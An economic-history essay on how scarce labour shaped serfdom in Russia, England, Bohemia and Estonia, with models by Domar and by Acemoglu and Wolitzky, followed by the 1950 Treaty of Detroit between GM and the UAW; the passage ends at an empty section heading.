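Most Russian peasants were not serfs. In 1858 private landlords owned 43% of the peasants in European Russia. Another 40% were state peasants, who lived on government land and paid fixed taxes. Serfs made up 0.1% of the rural population in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, and 83% in Mogilev, in what is now Belarus.

### How much custom and the village protected people

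The Battle Abbey list limited the abbey as well as John. It repeats the words "they say" because it records what local people told the abbey's officials. Macmillan's *Life on a Medieval Manor*, another translation of the list, shows that two of John's neighbours, William of Cayworth and William atte Grene, also had thirty acres each and owed the same dues as John. Dues therefore depended on the size of the farm, and a bailiff who demanded a third day of mowing from John would have had to argue with the whole village.

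Villagers also reported one another to the lord's own court. Fordham University's *The Abbot of Battle's Court at Brithwaltham*, a court record from 1293, shows a local man reporting William of Mescombe for blocking what was probably a watercourse, which cost William 12 pence. Edith of Upton was in trouble for felling trees on the lord's land. The king's judges generally would not hear a villein's complaint against his lord about his land. Custom strongly protected villeins against new demands, but it gave John no way to escape the existing ones.

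In much of Russia the village commune periodically redistributed land among households, so a growing family could get more. But the commune was also jointly responsible for its members' taxes. When a family left, its neighbours had to pay its share until the next census, so they also had a reason to want it to stay. Most lords did not commit to limits on their own power, but some did. The Sheremetevs, one of the richest noble families, ran their Voshchazhnikovo estate by settled rules, and both their income and their serfs' living standards improved.

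The economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas described serfdom as a bargain in which peasants gave labour in return for the lord's protection, according to *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (Conning and Kevane, 2005). The historian Robert Brenner agreed half-seriously, comparing the lords to a protection racket whose offer nobody could refuse. The Bohemian law against competition supports Brenner's comparison. If protection had been worth the labour peasants gave for it, lords would not have needed the state to stop neighbouring lords from offering it for less.

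### Why land alone gave the lord no income

*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains why a lord in a sparsely populated country, unlike a modern landowner, could not live on rent without stopping people from leaving. Its model starts with a country that has more good land than its people can farm, and where farming needs only land and labour.

Suppose land is so plentiful that any peasant can find an equally good plot and produce 100 a year working alone. A landowner who wants to hire a peasant has to pay at least 100, since the peasant can get that on his own farm. The hired peasant also produces 100, so the landowner is left with nothing. In the formula w = b + β(y − b), the outside option b equals the output y, so there is no surplus to bargain over.

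Now the government gives all the land to a small class of owners, and peasants have to work for one of them. If an owner offers 60, a neighbour who also has empty fields can offer 70 and still make 30 on each man. The bidding continues until the wage reaches about 100 and the owners' income is back to zero. Domar thought Russia was in this position before enserfment.

The last step is to forbid peasants to move. Neighbouring lords can then no longer bid for them, and each lord can take everything above what his peasants need to live on. If a peasant produces 100 a year and needs 50, the lord keeps 50. A lord with twenty peasants then has 1,000 a year, enough to feed a household and equip a horseman. Doubling his peasants would double his income, but doubling only his land would add nothing, because he would have no one to work the extra land.

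Domar concludes that free land, peasants who are free to move, and a class of landowners who do no work cannot all exist in one country at the same time, though any two can. Free land here means land so plentiful that it earns no rent. The northern United States had free land and free farmers in the colonial period and the nineteenth century, but no large class living off estates. Russia had free land and such a class, so its peasants could not be free. In a country with free peasants and idle landowners, land must be scarce.

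In reality some land is better than the rest, and a farmer needs seed, tools and animals. An owner of unusually good land could therefore hire a free worker and make some profit. But a good worker on high wages could soon save or borrow enough to start his own farm, so there would be too few such estates to support an army.

### When binding people stops paying

Domar also considers the opposite case, where the population grows until the land is crowded. Suppose the average peasant on an estate now produces 80, but one more would add only 50, since he would be weeding ground that others have already weeded. People without land will work for 50, because they need that much to survive. The lord can hire them as free workers and keep an average of 30 from each. A serf would need 50 to survive too, so the lord gains nothing by holding people by force.

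| Situation | An extra peasant adds | Each peasant gets | The lord keeps, per peasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful land, open to all | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Plentiful land, all owned by lords, peasants free to move | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Plentiful land, peasants forbidden to move | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Crowded land, peasants free to move | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Where population is dense, land is scarce and earns its owner a rent. Free workers are also less trouble than serfs, because a landowner can choose the best of several applicants, while custom protects the serfs he already has. Domar says the serfs "become free provided they stay poor". He thought much of western Europe was close to this point by 1300, when England had many landless men and lords could easily keep tenants. The Black Death then made labour scarce again, and he admitted that his model could not explain why serfdom did not return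 to England.

In this example, the peasant's income is 50 whether he is a serf on plentiful land or a free man on crowded land. The free man can marry and move as he likes, but the right to leave doesn't raise his wage because every other employer also pays 50. The ban on moving reduces a peasant's income most where other employers would pay a lot for his work.

Domar shows why lords might have kept serfs even if free people worked better. Suppose a free peasant produces 130, but competition has pushed his wage to 120. The lord makes 10 from him and 50 from a serf who produces 100 and eats 50. Freeing the serf would raise the country's output by 30 but cut the lord's income by 40. New technology wouldn't necessarily change this, since it can raise the free man's wage as fast as his output. Eli Whitney's cotton gin made American slavery more profitable.

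The model is weakest on politics. Plentiful land gives landowners a motive to bind people, but someone must also have the power to do it, and Domar takes that power as given. He says that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom. Russia imposed serfdom on Ukraine in the eighteenth century, when free land was no longer a condition for it, and the northern United States had plenty of land but few slaves. He uses "government" broadly, for any body that can keep order and compel people, including a single magnate. This helps the model cover cases like colonial Paraguay, where Spanish settlers enslaved local people at their own expense while the crown tried to stop them (Pastore 1990, *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights*).

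### How Russian peasants lost the right to move

Domar took his idea from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. Before 1550 most Russian peasants were free, and a hundred years later they were serfs. In the 103 years from the late fifteenth century, Moscow spent 50 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden, and it fought the Crimean Tatars almost constantly. Ivan the Terrible reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms in one of these wars. Taxes could not pay for such an army, and trade was too small to help. The government therefore paid its soldiers, known as servitors, in land, and the peasants living there were supposed to support them.

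The land was useful only if peasants stayed on it, and many were leaving. After 1552 Moscow conquered the Volga valley, which opened up large areas of better soil. Peasants moved there to escape high taxes, Tatar raids and Ivan's campaign of terror against his own subjects, and the old centre of the country emptied. Each new conquest made more land available, which made peasants harder to keep.

Landowners competed hard for the peasants who remained. Great magnates usually won because they could offer privileges and protection that a servitor with a small estate could not match, so they wanted peasants to be free to move, and the servitors did not. Between 1598 and 1613, civil war and invasion ruined many of the magnates, whom Ivan had already weakened, and the peasants lost the only powerful people with an interest in their freedom. In 1610 and 1611, leaders of the gentry negotiating to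 put a Polish prince on the Russian throne asked for a clause forbidding peasants to move.

Historians disagree about what finally stopped Russian peasants from leaving. Kliuchevsky thought it was debt, because landlords lent newcomers money they could never repay. Others stress the laws that first limited and then banned moving. Domar leans toward the laws, since a government would hardly need to forbid people to leave if their debts already stopped them. The law code of 1649 made leaving a criminal offence. Barkey and Batzell argue in *Comparisons across Empires* that the decisive pressure came from impoverished servitors, and that enserfment helped the state calm the country after a rebellion in 1648.

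*All Along the Watchtower* (Matranga and Natkhov, 2025) gives soldiers an even larger role. Moscow built lines of forts against nomads on its southern frontier and gave the defenders land nearby. The defenders could not farm while on duty, and they struggled to attract peasants because the government had chosen the land for defence, not for its soil. They therefore pressed for serfdom. To test whether the forts mattered, Matranga and Natkhov used terrain maps to work out the most likely invasion routes and where a defence line should run. Serfs were unusually common along that line, but merchants, artisans and other peasants were not. Small estates of up to five peasant households, about enough to support one cavalryman, were also common there.

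Matranga and Natkhov conclude that politics mattered more than the ratio of land to labour. Their conclusion is convincing for the places where serfdom was strongest, but it is a weaker objection to Domar, who was explaining why the whole country adopted serfdom. The soldiers in their account also faced the same problem that Domar describes. They had land and needed labour, but other people could outbid them for it.

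### Wealth counted in souls

Russian taxes shifted from land to labor, which was scarcer. In the seventeenth century the government replaced its basic land tax with a tax on households, and Peter the Great replaced that with a tax on each male. The people on the tax register were called souls, and a landowner's standing depended on how many he had.

Domar noted that nineteenth-century Russian fiction often measures a landowner's wealth in serfs, or "souls", and seldom mentions how much land he has. In Pushkin's *Dubrovsky* a modest landowner has seventy souls and a prince has three thousand. In *The Captain's Daughter* an officer's wife is impressed that a young man's father has three hundred. Goncharov's idle Oblomov lives on the work of three hundred and fifty. The hero of Gogol's *Dead Souls* buys serfs who have died since the last census, because they still count as property on paper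 and he can borrow against them. Landowners still measured their standing by the number of serfs they owned, although by then peasants were probably no longer scarce in much of the country.

### What changed after 1861

Alexander II's decree of 1861 freed the serfs at once. Landlords could no longer sell them, punish them or raise what they owed. Peasants got land later, and had to buy their plots from the landlord through the commune. The state lent them 80% of the price, to be repaid over 49 years. The last of these contracts took effect in the early 1880s.

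Markevich and Zhuravskaya measured the effects by comparing 46 provinces. Provinces with few serfs had little to gain from the 1861 decree, so if serfdom had been holding farming back, provinces with many serfs should have started to catch up afterward. A simple comparison could mislead, because serfs were concentrated around Moscow, where other conditions also differed. The researchers therefore also used the effects of a change in 1764, when Catherine the Great took over the Church's estates and turned their serfs into state peasants. As a result, provinces where monasteries had owned many people had fewer serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with how well they farmed.

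Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) report that the serf provinces had lagged behind and then partly caught up. According to *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, abolition raised Russia's output by 17.7% in the second half of the nineteenth century, with gains of 16% in farming and 37% in industry. Children born to former serf families after 1861 grew about 0.8 centimetres taller than they would have under serfdom, which suggests they ate better. Three quarters of the gain came within ten years.

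Such a fast improvement needs a cause that could act quickly, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya point to what economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a serf produces 100 and owes 50. If he works harder and produces 110, he keeps the extra 10 this year, but the landlord notices and demands 60 next year. The serf then works harder for the same 50, so he would have done better to hide how much he could produce. After 1861 the payment was fixed, so he could keep the extra 10 each year. The evidence fits this account well. Yields rose only in provinces where landlords had regularly changed their demands, and former serfs also began to choose crops suited to the local climate and market prices.

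The land reform undid almost half of the gain in farming. In communes that redistributed land, a family that improved a strip might lose it in the next reshuffle. Communes that let families keep their strips did not have this problem.

Russia's income per person barely grew in the three decades after 1861. This is consistent with the 17.7% gain, which is relative to what Russia would have been had serfdom continued, but it makes the gain harder to see in the national figures. The slow growth also suggests that former serfs were eating better partly because landlords were taking less. They still could not leave easily, because a peasant who wanted to work in a town needed a passport that the commune controlled, and his neighbours would have to cover his taxes if he went.

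## Labour scarcity after the Black Death: why serfdom ended in England and grew in the east

In 1348 and 1349 the Black Death killed about half the people of England. It came back in 1361, when perhaps 15% died, and several more times before 1400. Bailey (2024), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, puts the population at about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s and 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. Lords who had been able to choose among landless men now had empty farms and too few people to bring in the harvest. Many people expect AI to have the opposite effect on workers, because it could make human labour easier to replace.

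English serfdom faded after the Black Death. By Domar's reasoning it should have become harsher, since plentiful land gives lords a strong motive to stop peasants from leaving. Lords in Bohemia, Poland and Prussia also had more land than people to work it, and they began demanding more forced labour at about the time it was disappearing from England.

### Postan, Brenner and Domar

The historian Michael Postan explained the end of serfdom in England by changes in population. He argued that population growth in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries left serfs with nowhere better to go, so lords could demand more from them. After the plague, a serf could find a vacant farm on another estate or work in a town. North and Thomas used the same reasoning to explain the decline of serfdom across western Europe.

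Landowners could then bid against each other, as in Domar's example, even for men who were legally serfs. A lord whose villein had a better offer elsewhere could match it or be left with an empty farm. Serfdom can gradually weaken this way even if no lord wants to free anyone, as long as each lord prefers a tenant on easy terms to an empty farm.

Robert Brenner attacked this explanation in 1976. He pointed out that land became plentiful across Europe after the plague, yet serfdom declined in some countries and grew harsher in others. He concluded that the struggle between lords and peasants, not the supply of labour, decided the outcome. Domar's theory had the opposite problem to Postan's, since it fitted Russia but, as he admitted, not England.

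Brenner's comparison is complicated by the fact that the plague may not have been the same shock everywhere, since historians disagree about how many people its first outbreak killed in Poland and Bohemia. The timing also complicates it. Bohemian lords were increasing labour dues by the late fourteenth century, but the laws that entitled them to demand more work and restrict movement date from 1450 to 1500, and burdens rose sharply again during the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648. According to the historian Marian Małowist, lords in eastern Europe had made concessions to peasants in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when the region was also thinly populated. Scarce labour thus seems to have helped peasants in one period and hurt them in another within the same region, which no theory that gives scarcity a single effect can explain.

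### How English employers tried to hold wages down

Edward III's government issued the Ordinance of Labourers in June 1349, while people were still dying of plague, and Parliament followed with the Statute of Labourers in February 1351. The two laws capped wages at their pre-plague level, favoured yearly contracts over day wages, and required able-bodied people without work to accept it when offered. They also banned workers from leaving home for a job elsewhere if there was work nearby. Offenders faced fines, the stocks or prison.

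These laws covered free workers as well as serfs. Like a ban on peasant movement, they were meant to stop employers from bidding against each other, but they failed. A carpenter's daily wage rose 43%, from 3 pence in the early 1340s to 4.3 pence in the early 1370s. The rate for a thatcher and his assistant rose 63%, from 3.5 pence to 5.7 pence. The Archbishop of Canterbury capped priests' pay in 1350, and when he repeated the order in 1362 it was a token gesture.

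Money wages give only a rough idea of how much better off workers were, because many employers paid partly in food. At Battle Abbey, the meals given to a villein for mowing had been worth more than half the value of his work. A worker who received similar meals in 1350 was partly protected from the high food prices that followed the plague, while one paid only in coin might have found that his higher day rate bought no more bread than before. Food prices had fallen by the 1380s, so the same money wage bought more.

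Payment in food also made the cap easier to get round. Bailey notes that many lords paid more than the legal rate and added extra food and drink to attract workers. Records of cash wages leave out these extras, so they can understate how much employers gave workers. Cash was an even smaller part of the pay of servants who lived and ate with their employers, so a carpenter's day rate is a poor guide to how they fared.

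### Why the labour laws failed

Bailey gives several reasons for the failure. Parliament was trying to fix wages in an emergency, after the largest sudden loss of workers on record. The government had never regulated hired labour before. Hired labour already made up about a third of all productive labour, so people looking for work had many possible employers. The government also had very few officials. The justices it appointed met four times a year in each county and relied on local juries to report offenders.

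At first the juries had good reason to do so, because the fines reduced their own community's taxes. Enforcement was brisk in the early 1350s. In 1352 the justices collected just over £84 at Colchester, in Essex, or about 6,750 days' wages for a carpenter at the old rate. The government ended the tax relief in the late 1350s, and enforcement weakened at about the same time.

Lords could have enforced the labour laws in their own courts. Bailey searched the records of eight manors between 1350 and 1400, mainly those of powerful lords who depended on hired workers. At seven of them, nobody faced a public charge under the laws in more than 500 court sessions. At the eighth, the small market town of Brandon in Suffolk, the court fined 13 people for leaving at harvest time, 11 of them in a single case in 1396. Colchester's own court handled five such cases in 12 years of records. These counts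 are strong evidence against the view, usual among historians until then, that the laws were a case of employers acting together against workers, because Bailey recorded the courts with no cases as carefully as those with some.

Most employers were craftsmen, traders and better-off peasants, including some serfs, and manorial lords were a small minority. Bailey can't tell whether jurors disagreed with the labour laws or feared the trouble that enforcing them would cause. Fear would have been reasonable, since in 1381 rebels from Essex and Kent entered London and demanded an end to serfdom. Jurors may also have expected to hire workers from outside the village themselves, at wages above the legal limit.

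Individual employers did go to court when they lost a worker. The Court of Common Pleas, a royal court that heard private disputes, dealt with 61 cases under the labour laws in one term of 1355 and 272 in the same term of 1365. In a sample of five such terms, more than a third of the cases accused a rival employer of taking on a worker who had left early. Where the record gives the employer's occupation, nearly half of those suing were parish clergy or heads of small religious houses, who had modest means but needed servants.

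The laws even weakened some lords' claims to their serfs' labour. They applied to free people and serfs alike, so another employer's contract could compete with a lord's old right. They also bound both sides of a contract, so a servant could justify leaving if the master had not paid what he promised. In five rural manors, workers claiming unpaid wages brought two thirds of the employment lawsuits, although there were only 27 such lawsuits in half a century.

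Brenner was therefore right that power mattered. But the English evidence shows that the lords could not stop employers from competing for workers, even though they had a motive, the king's support, a national law and their own courts.

### A model in which scarcity can work either way

Postan and Domar each described a real effect of scarce labour, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky put both into one model. An employer starts with a worker already in his power. He decides how much to invest in coercion, g, and then offers her a contract. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and her effort sets the chance of success, a. A success produces x units of output, which he sells at a price P, and a failure produces nothing. He can pay her after a success and punish her after a failure. If she refuses the contract and runs away, she gets

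ū − g

Here ū is the worker's outside option, written b in the wage formula. The employer has no reason to offer her a contract worth more than ū minus the harm he can do her. If freedom would be worth 40 to her and he can do harm worth 10, he can keep her with a contract worth 30, net of the effort it demands.

The model's main result is that employers coerce most when they want people to work hard. Coercion saves an employer money mainly by reducing what he pays the worker, and he pays her only when she succeeds. A threat of size 10 lets him cut that payment by 10, which saves him 5 on average if she succeeds half the time and 8 if she succeeds four times in five. Suppose a threat of size g costs him g²/40, and the worker succeeds with probability a. One more unit of threat then costs him about g/20 and saves him a, so he increases the threat until g = 20a. He chooses a threat of 10 when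 a is 0.5 and 16 when a is 0.8. If her outside option is worth 40, she ends up with 30 in the first case and 24 in the second, so she is worse off when she produces more.

This is the opposite of what happened to the weaver, who earned more when her work became more valuable. A coerced worker does better with a less productive employer, who gains less from forcing her to work hard. She also has a reason to hide her skill at the employer's work and to learn skills useful elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of the two sides, because the employer spends resources to take from the worker.

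Scarce labour has two opposing effects on how much the employer coerces. Fewer workers produce less, so the price of output rises and a successful harvest is worth more to him. He therefore wants more effort and uses more coercion to get it, which is close to Domar's idea. Scarcity also raises wages outside the estate, which increases ū. To get high effort, the employer must then pay more after a success, because the worker could live better elsewhere. He settles for less effort and coerces less, as Postan would predict.

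Scarcity therefore increases coercion only if it raises the value of a successful harvest, Px, by more than it raises the outside option. The invented figures below show how the same population loss could lead to different results.

| | Value of a successful harvest (Px) | Outside option (ū) | Difference | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
| After it, with farms and towns open to runaways | 110 | 70 | 40 | Falls |
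| After it, with strong foreign demand for grain and few places to go | 130 | 45 | 85 | Rises |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second row of the table resembles western Europe and the third row resembles the east. Western buyers wanted eastern grain, which kept its price high, and the east had fewer and weaker towns for serfs to escape to. A fall in population can therefore strengthen or weaken serfdom, depending on prices and on where people can go. This answers Brenner's main argument, which was that population could not be the cause because the outcomes in east and west were opposite.

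Runaways also had to worry about falling into the hands of another lord. In the model this happens with probability γ (gamma), and the outside option becomes

ū = ũ − γG / (1 − γ)

where ũ is what a person earns in the free part of the economy and G is the average level of coercion. If ũ is 60 and G is 5, a runaway with an even chance of meeting another coercive lord has an outside option of 55. If the chance is 80%, it falls to 40. Each lord who uses more force lowers the outside option of serfs on every other estate, and this effect is greatest where there is little free work to run to.

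Scarcity can also reduce coercion by making it less worthwhile to hire guards and overseers. Lords may have to pay for them before knowing how many workers they will have, and if there are too few workers to go round, some of that money is wasted.

The model only partly answers Brenner's question. It includes a cost of coercion, which depends mostly on the law and on whether the authorities will help, but it doesn't explain why that cost was low in Prussia and high in England. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say a full account would need to include the politics. Their description of the east is a plausible reading of history, but they didn't measure the two effects. Testing it across countries would require data on output prices, outside wages and the strength of the law in each country, which Klein and Ogilvie say have not survived.

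### A test in Bohemia

Klein and Ogilvie instead compared villages within Bohemia, which were all under the same state and the same basic law of serfdom. They also controlled for differences between lords' estates. The 1757 tax register they used lists labour dues as well as the land and number of households in each village. The average household had about nine hectares, and a family needed a little over four to live from farming alone.

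Among about three quarters of villages, Klein and Ogilvie found that those with 10% more land per household owed 2% to 3.4% more human labour. For the average village, which owed 27 days a week, that is an extra half-day to one day a week, shared among all its households. The link was about three times as strong when they included the work of oxen and horses. It weakened as land became more plentiful and vanished in the few villages with more than about 30 hectares per household, where Klein and Ogilvie think people needed nearly all their time to feed themselves.

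They found no sign that nearby towns lightened the dues. Bohemian towns offered little escape. Prague had about 60,000 people, and no other town had more than 8,000. Most townspeople lived in towns that belonged to a lord and still needed his permission to move. The result fits the third row of the table, in which serfs have few places to go.

Klein and Ogilvie returned to the question in a 2021 version with the economist Jeremy Edwards. Their first result might have reflected something they had not measured, such as the mix of skilled and unskilled work on a lord's land, that affected both farm size and labour dues. They matched 5,199 of the villages to a tax register of 1654, used land per holding at that date to predict land per holding in 1757, and based the comparison only on the predicted part. The effect became larger. In villages with little land per household, 10% more land now went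 with almost 4% more human labour, and with over 10% more human and animal labour combined. This method accounts for influences that arose after 1654 but not for older ones, such as a landscape that had suited both big farms and heavy dues since the village began.

A more basic difficulty is that Bohemian lords set labour dues partly according to the size of a household's farm. Full peasants owed the most and had to bring animals, while cottagers owed less and brought none. A village of large farms would therefore owe more labour even if its lord never thought about scarcity, just as John of Cayworth and his neighbours owed the same work because each held thirty acres. This could also explain why the link is so much stronger when the figures include oxen and horses. Klein and Ogilvie's explanation is that a lord can more easily see whether a team of oxen has turned up than whether a man is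 working hard. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

Klein and Ogilvie hold institutions constant, so they can show how much labour lords demanded in different villages when all the lords already had the power to demand it, but not how lords got that power or why English lords lost it. Their result therefore does not contradict Brenner on the differences between countries, where they accept that politics may have mattered most.

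### A test with plague deaths in Estonia

Estonia offers a better test of the effect of labour scarcity, because plague struck there while serfdom was in force and killed very different numbers of people on neighbouring estates. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied outbreaks in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. The last and worst cut Estonia's population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Some manors lost nobody, while on others every serf died. Raster found that soil, climate, distance to roads and earlier labour dues did not predict which manors within a county had more deaths, so it is unlikely that the manors with many deaths were already the harsher ones.

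Estonian lords kept written lists of the days of work each household owed and the amount of land it held. Raster measured coercion as days of work per week for each *haken*, a unit of about six hectares. This avoids the problem with the Bohemian figures, because a household with a bigger farm counts as more coerced only if it also owes more labour per hectare.

The lists of 1732 show an average of 27.5 days a week per *haken*, so a household with a quarter of a *haken* would have owed about seven days a week in total. Serfs owed more on manors that had lost more people. Where the loss was larger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between manors, they owed about 2.2 more days a week per *haken*, or 8%. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to separate the effect of the disease from other population changes, the estimate rose to about 5 days. That estimate is imprecise, and the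 true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 days. The two earlier plagues had much smaller effects, of about 3% and 2% of the average dues.

With fewer people and the same fields, land should have become cheaper. In England, tenants could get better terms by moving to a lord with an empty farm. In Estonia, lords demanded more days of work for the same amount of land, because they still wanted their own fields ploughed and could make the survivors do the work of the dead. Raster also found a stronger effect where serfs had fewer outside options. A small German-speaking elite controlled access to the towns and cooperated to return runaways, and Estonian serfs were easy to identify by their language. The towns had lost people to the plague too, but serfs who couldn't get in gained little from the shortage of workers there.

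This is the strongest evidence that Domar's effect was real, but it comes from Estonia, a small territory with an unusually sharp divide between lords and peasants. Russia took over Estonia in the middle of the worst plague and strengthened the lords' position. The change of ruler affected all the manors, so it doesn't explain why those with more deaths had heavier dues, but it may help explain why the lords could demand so much.

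### Who reported the people who left

Like English lords, each eastern lord stood to gain by taking in runaway serfs, although lords as a group gained if nobody did. In Bohemia the state solved this problem by banning competition for serfs. According to Klein and Ogilvie, lords had to send back other lords' serfs and punish them, so a lord could refrain from poaching with some confidence that his neighbours would too.

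Lords also gave villagers a reason to help keep serfs from leaving. A Bohemian village owed its labour as a group, so when one household left illegally, the others had to do its work. Villages reported runaways to the lord or punished them themselves. To leave lawfully, a serf needed consent and often had to pay a fee, find a guarantor or provide a replacement. A serf who left without consent could lose his farm and inheritance, and his relatives might suffer for it. English jurors had a similar interest in reporting people only while the fines reduced their taxes. After that, jurors who needed to hire workers stood to lose by enforcing the law.

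So village organisation could strengthen either side, helping English villagers protect their customary dues and Bohemian lords keep their workforce. If Brenner's class power means only how well peasants could act together, it does not explain this difference, because much also depended on what peasants had to gain by cooperating with the lord.

Even in Bohemia, scarce labour sometimes improved people's terms. After the Thirty Years War many villages had empty farms, and lords offered building timber and lower dues to anyone who would take one on. Most of these concessions lasted about three years, or until the village was full. In 1684 Gottfried Ullrich, a serf in the village of Ludvíkov, got one more year at the reduced rate. The lord's office told him he would owe the full dues once all the farms there had tenants again.

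## Large firms, unions and the postwar middle class

In 1945 American car workers had reason to fear that their gains would be temporary, as the low dues in Ludvíkov had been. The Second World War had made labour scarce and raised their pay, but most of them could remember 1933, when nearly a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. Within five years their union had a contract with the country's largest manufacturer that fixed future raises in advance.

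In the postwar decades, a job in a large firm gave millions of people a wage, protection from dismissal, a path to better jobs, a pension and, in America, health insurance. Many of them owned no land or business and had left school early. Their middle-class living depended on belonging to a firm and, often, a union.

### How a few workers could stop a factory

On 30 December 1936, workers at two General Motors (GM) body plants in Flint, Michigan, sat down by their machines and refused to leave for six weeks. The plants held the dies that stamped bodies for many of GM's models, so a few thousand strikers shut down most of a company with more than 200,000 employees. In February GM agreed to bargain with their union, the United Auto Workers (UAW).

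The strike worked because GM made cars on an assembly line. If one of twenty weavers in a workshop refuses to work, the owner loses a twentieth of his cloth. On an assembly line, every car has to pass through every station, so the owner loses all production if the workers at one station stop and he can't replace them. Strikers who sat inside the building were very hard to replace.

Full employment also helped. When every plant in Detroit was hiring, a worker who lost one job could soon find another, and an employer could not draw on a pool of unemployed workers to replace strikers. The war ended the mass unemployment of the 1930s, and by 1969 the American unemployment rate was 3.5%.

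The government also took the workers' side, which Edward III's Parliament had not. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector employees a legal right to organise and limited what employers could do to stop them. During the war the National War Labor Board, which settled disputes, let unions at firms with defence contracts enrol new employees automatically and take dues out of their pay. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) traces the results using more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup polls. From 1937 to 1940, between 11% and 15% of households had a union member. The share roughly doubled during the war and peaked in the early 1950s.

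The board effectively froze wages but did not count employers' payments into pension and health plans as wages. Levy and Temin (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, add that the Revenue Act of 1942 taxed wartime profits heavily but exempted the money firms spent on these plans. Firms short of workers therefore offered insurance and pensions, much as English lords had got around the Statute of Labourers by offering extra food and drink. The American benefits outlasted the wage controls, and most working-age Americans still get their health insurance through a job.

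### The Treaty of Detroit, clause by clause

At first the UAW wanted a say in how GM ran its business. During a 113-day strike in 1945 and 1946, Walter Reuther, who became the union's president soon afterwards, asked GM to raise wages by 30% without raising car prices, and to open its books to prove that it could afford this. GM refused to negotiate over its prices.

GM's president, Charles Wilson, proposed the arrangement that followed. The company was spending $3.5 billion on expansion and needed uninterrupted production, and Wilson expected inflation to continue. In 1948 he offered to tie wages to the cost of living and add a small raise each year for rising productivity. Reuther thought the yearly raise was too low, but he signed a two-year contract. In May 1950 the two sides agreed on a five-year version, which *Fortune* magazine named the Treaty of Detroit. It covered 275,000 workers,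 according to a left-wing newspaper report, Jason (1950), *UAW's Contract Victory at GM Marks a Turning Point*.

The terms below come mainly from TIME's *Peace Is Profitable*, and the pension formula from the UAW's own history.

| Clause | What GM and the union agreed in 1950 |
|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, without strikes |
| Improvement factor | A raise of 4¢ an hour every year |
| Cost of living | An allowance, then 3¢ an hour, that rises and falls with consumer prices but cannot take pay below the new basic wage |
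| Pension | $1.50 a month for each year of service |
| Health | GM pays half the cost of medical and hospital insurance, and sick pay rises to at most $45.50 a week |
| Union membership | Members must stay in the union until the contract ends, and new employees must join for at least a year |

GM's pension rewarded workers for staying. A worker who retired after 25 years would get $37.50 a month from the company on top of Social Security. Ford had agreed in 1949 to a pension of $100 a month that included Social Security, so any rise in Social Security reduced what Ford paid. Under GM's formula, the company's payment no longer depended on Social Security. Chrysler workers struck for 104 days in the winter of 1950 because the company had promised a pension but would not set money aside to pay for it.

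### What the two wage rules did to a wage

GM added a cent an hour for each rise of 1.14 points in the government's consumer price index, which stood a little below 170 in the spring of 1950. The formula kept pay in line with prices for someone earning about $1.50 an hour, because 1.14 points was about two thirds of 1% of the index and a cent was two thirds of 1% of $1.50.

The table assumes that a worker earned $1.50 just before the contract, the index started at 171, and prices then rose 3% a year. GM paid the first 4¢ at once, and the table counts cost-of-living increases only in whole cents.

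| | Improvement raises so far | Cost-of-living raises so far | Hourly wage | What it would buy at 1950 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 4¢ | 0 | $1.54 | $1.54 |
| After 1 year | 8¢ | 4¢ | $1.62 | $1.57 |
| After 2 years | 12¢ | 9¢ | $1.71 | $1.61 |
| After 3 years | 16¢ | 13¢ | $1.79 | $1.64 |
| After 4 years | 20¢ | 18¢ | $1.88 | $1.67 |
| After 5 years | 20¢ | 23¢ | $1.93 | $1.66 |

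Together, the improvement raises and the cost-of-living rule increase the wage by 43¢ and its buying power by 11%, so the worker keeps up with prices and gains a little each year. With the improvement raises alone, he would finish on $1.70, which would buy what $1.47 had bought in 1950, leaving him poorer than when he started. With the cost-of-living rule alone, he would finish on $1.73, worth $1.49 at 1950 prices.

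Prices rose much faster at first because the Korean War began a month after the contract. By 1952, according to TIME's *Wages & Salaries*, the cost-of-living allowance had grown from 3¢ to 26¢, while three improvement raises had added 12¢. The union wanted GM to move 21¢ of the allowance into the basic wage, where a fall in prices could not remove it. GM did not have to reopen the contract before 1955, but it did so in May 1953. According to MotorCities, it raised the basic wage, increased the improvement factor to 5¢ and gave skilled workers an extra 10¢.

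The skilled workers had a grievance because the same raise in cents was a smaller percentage of their higher pay. If two workers earning $1.00 and $2.50 an hour both receive 43¢ more, the lower wage rises by 43% and the higher one by 17%. After five years of 3% inflation, the better-paid worker has gained only about 1% in buying power, and his wage is about twice the other worker's instead of 2.5 times. The contract therefore narrowed pay gaps inside GM automatically. In 1955 the two sides changed the improvement factor to 6¢ or 2.5%, whichever was higher, as the Detroit Free Press reported. The percentage was worth more only to workers earning over $2.40, so the change slowed the narrowing among the best paid.

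Raising pay in line with productivity need not reduce profits. Walter Heller, who had been President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, explained why in 1966. Suppose an hour's output sells for $5.00, with $3.00 going to workers and $2.00 to everything else. If output and pay both rise by 3%, workers get $3.09 and $2.06 is left for everything else, so both amounts rise by 3%. GM could afford its promise as long as output per worker kept rising, and across the economy output per worker roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973.

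Other employers soon followed. In December 1950 Chrysler voluntarily reopened its contract to add both wage clauses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1951). Levy and Temin cite research showing that wages in a group of heavy industries moved almost identically through the 1950s, and that pay in some other industries followed. Many firms without unions offered similar terms, partly to keep unions out.

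### Ladders inside the firm

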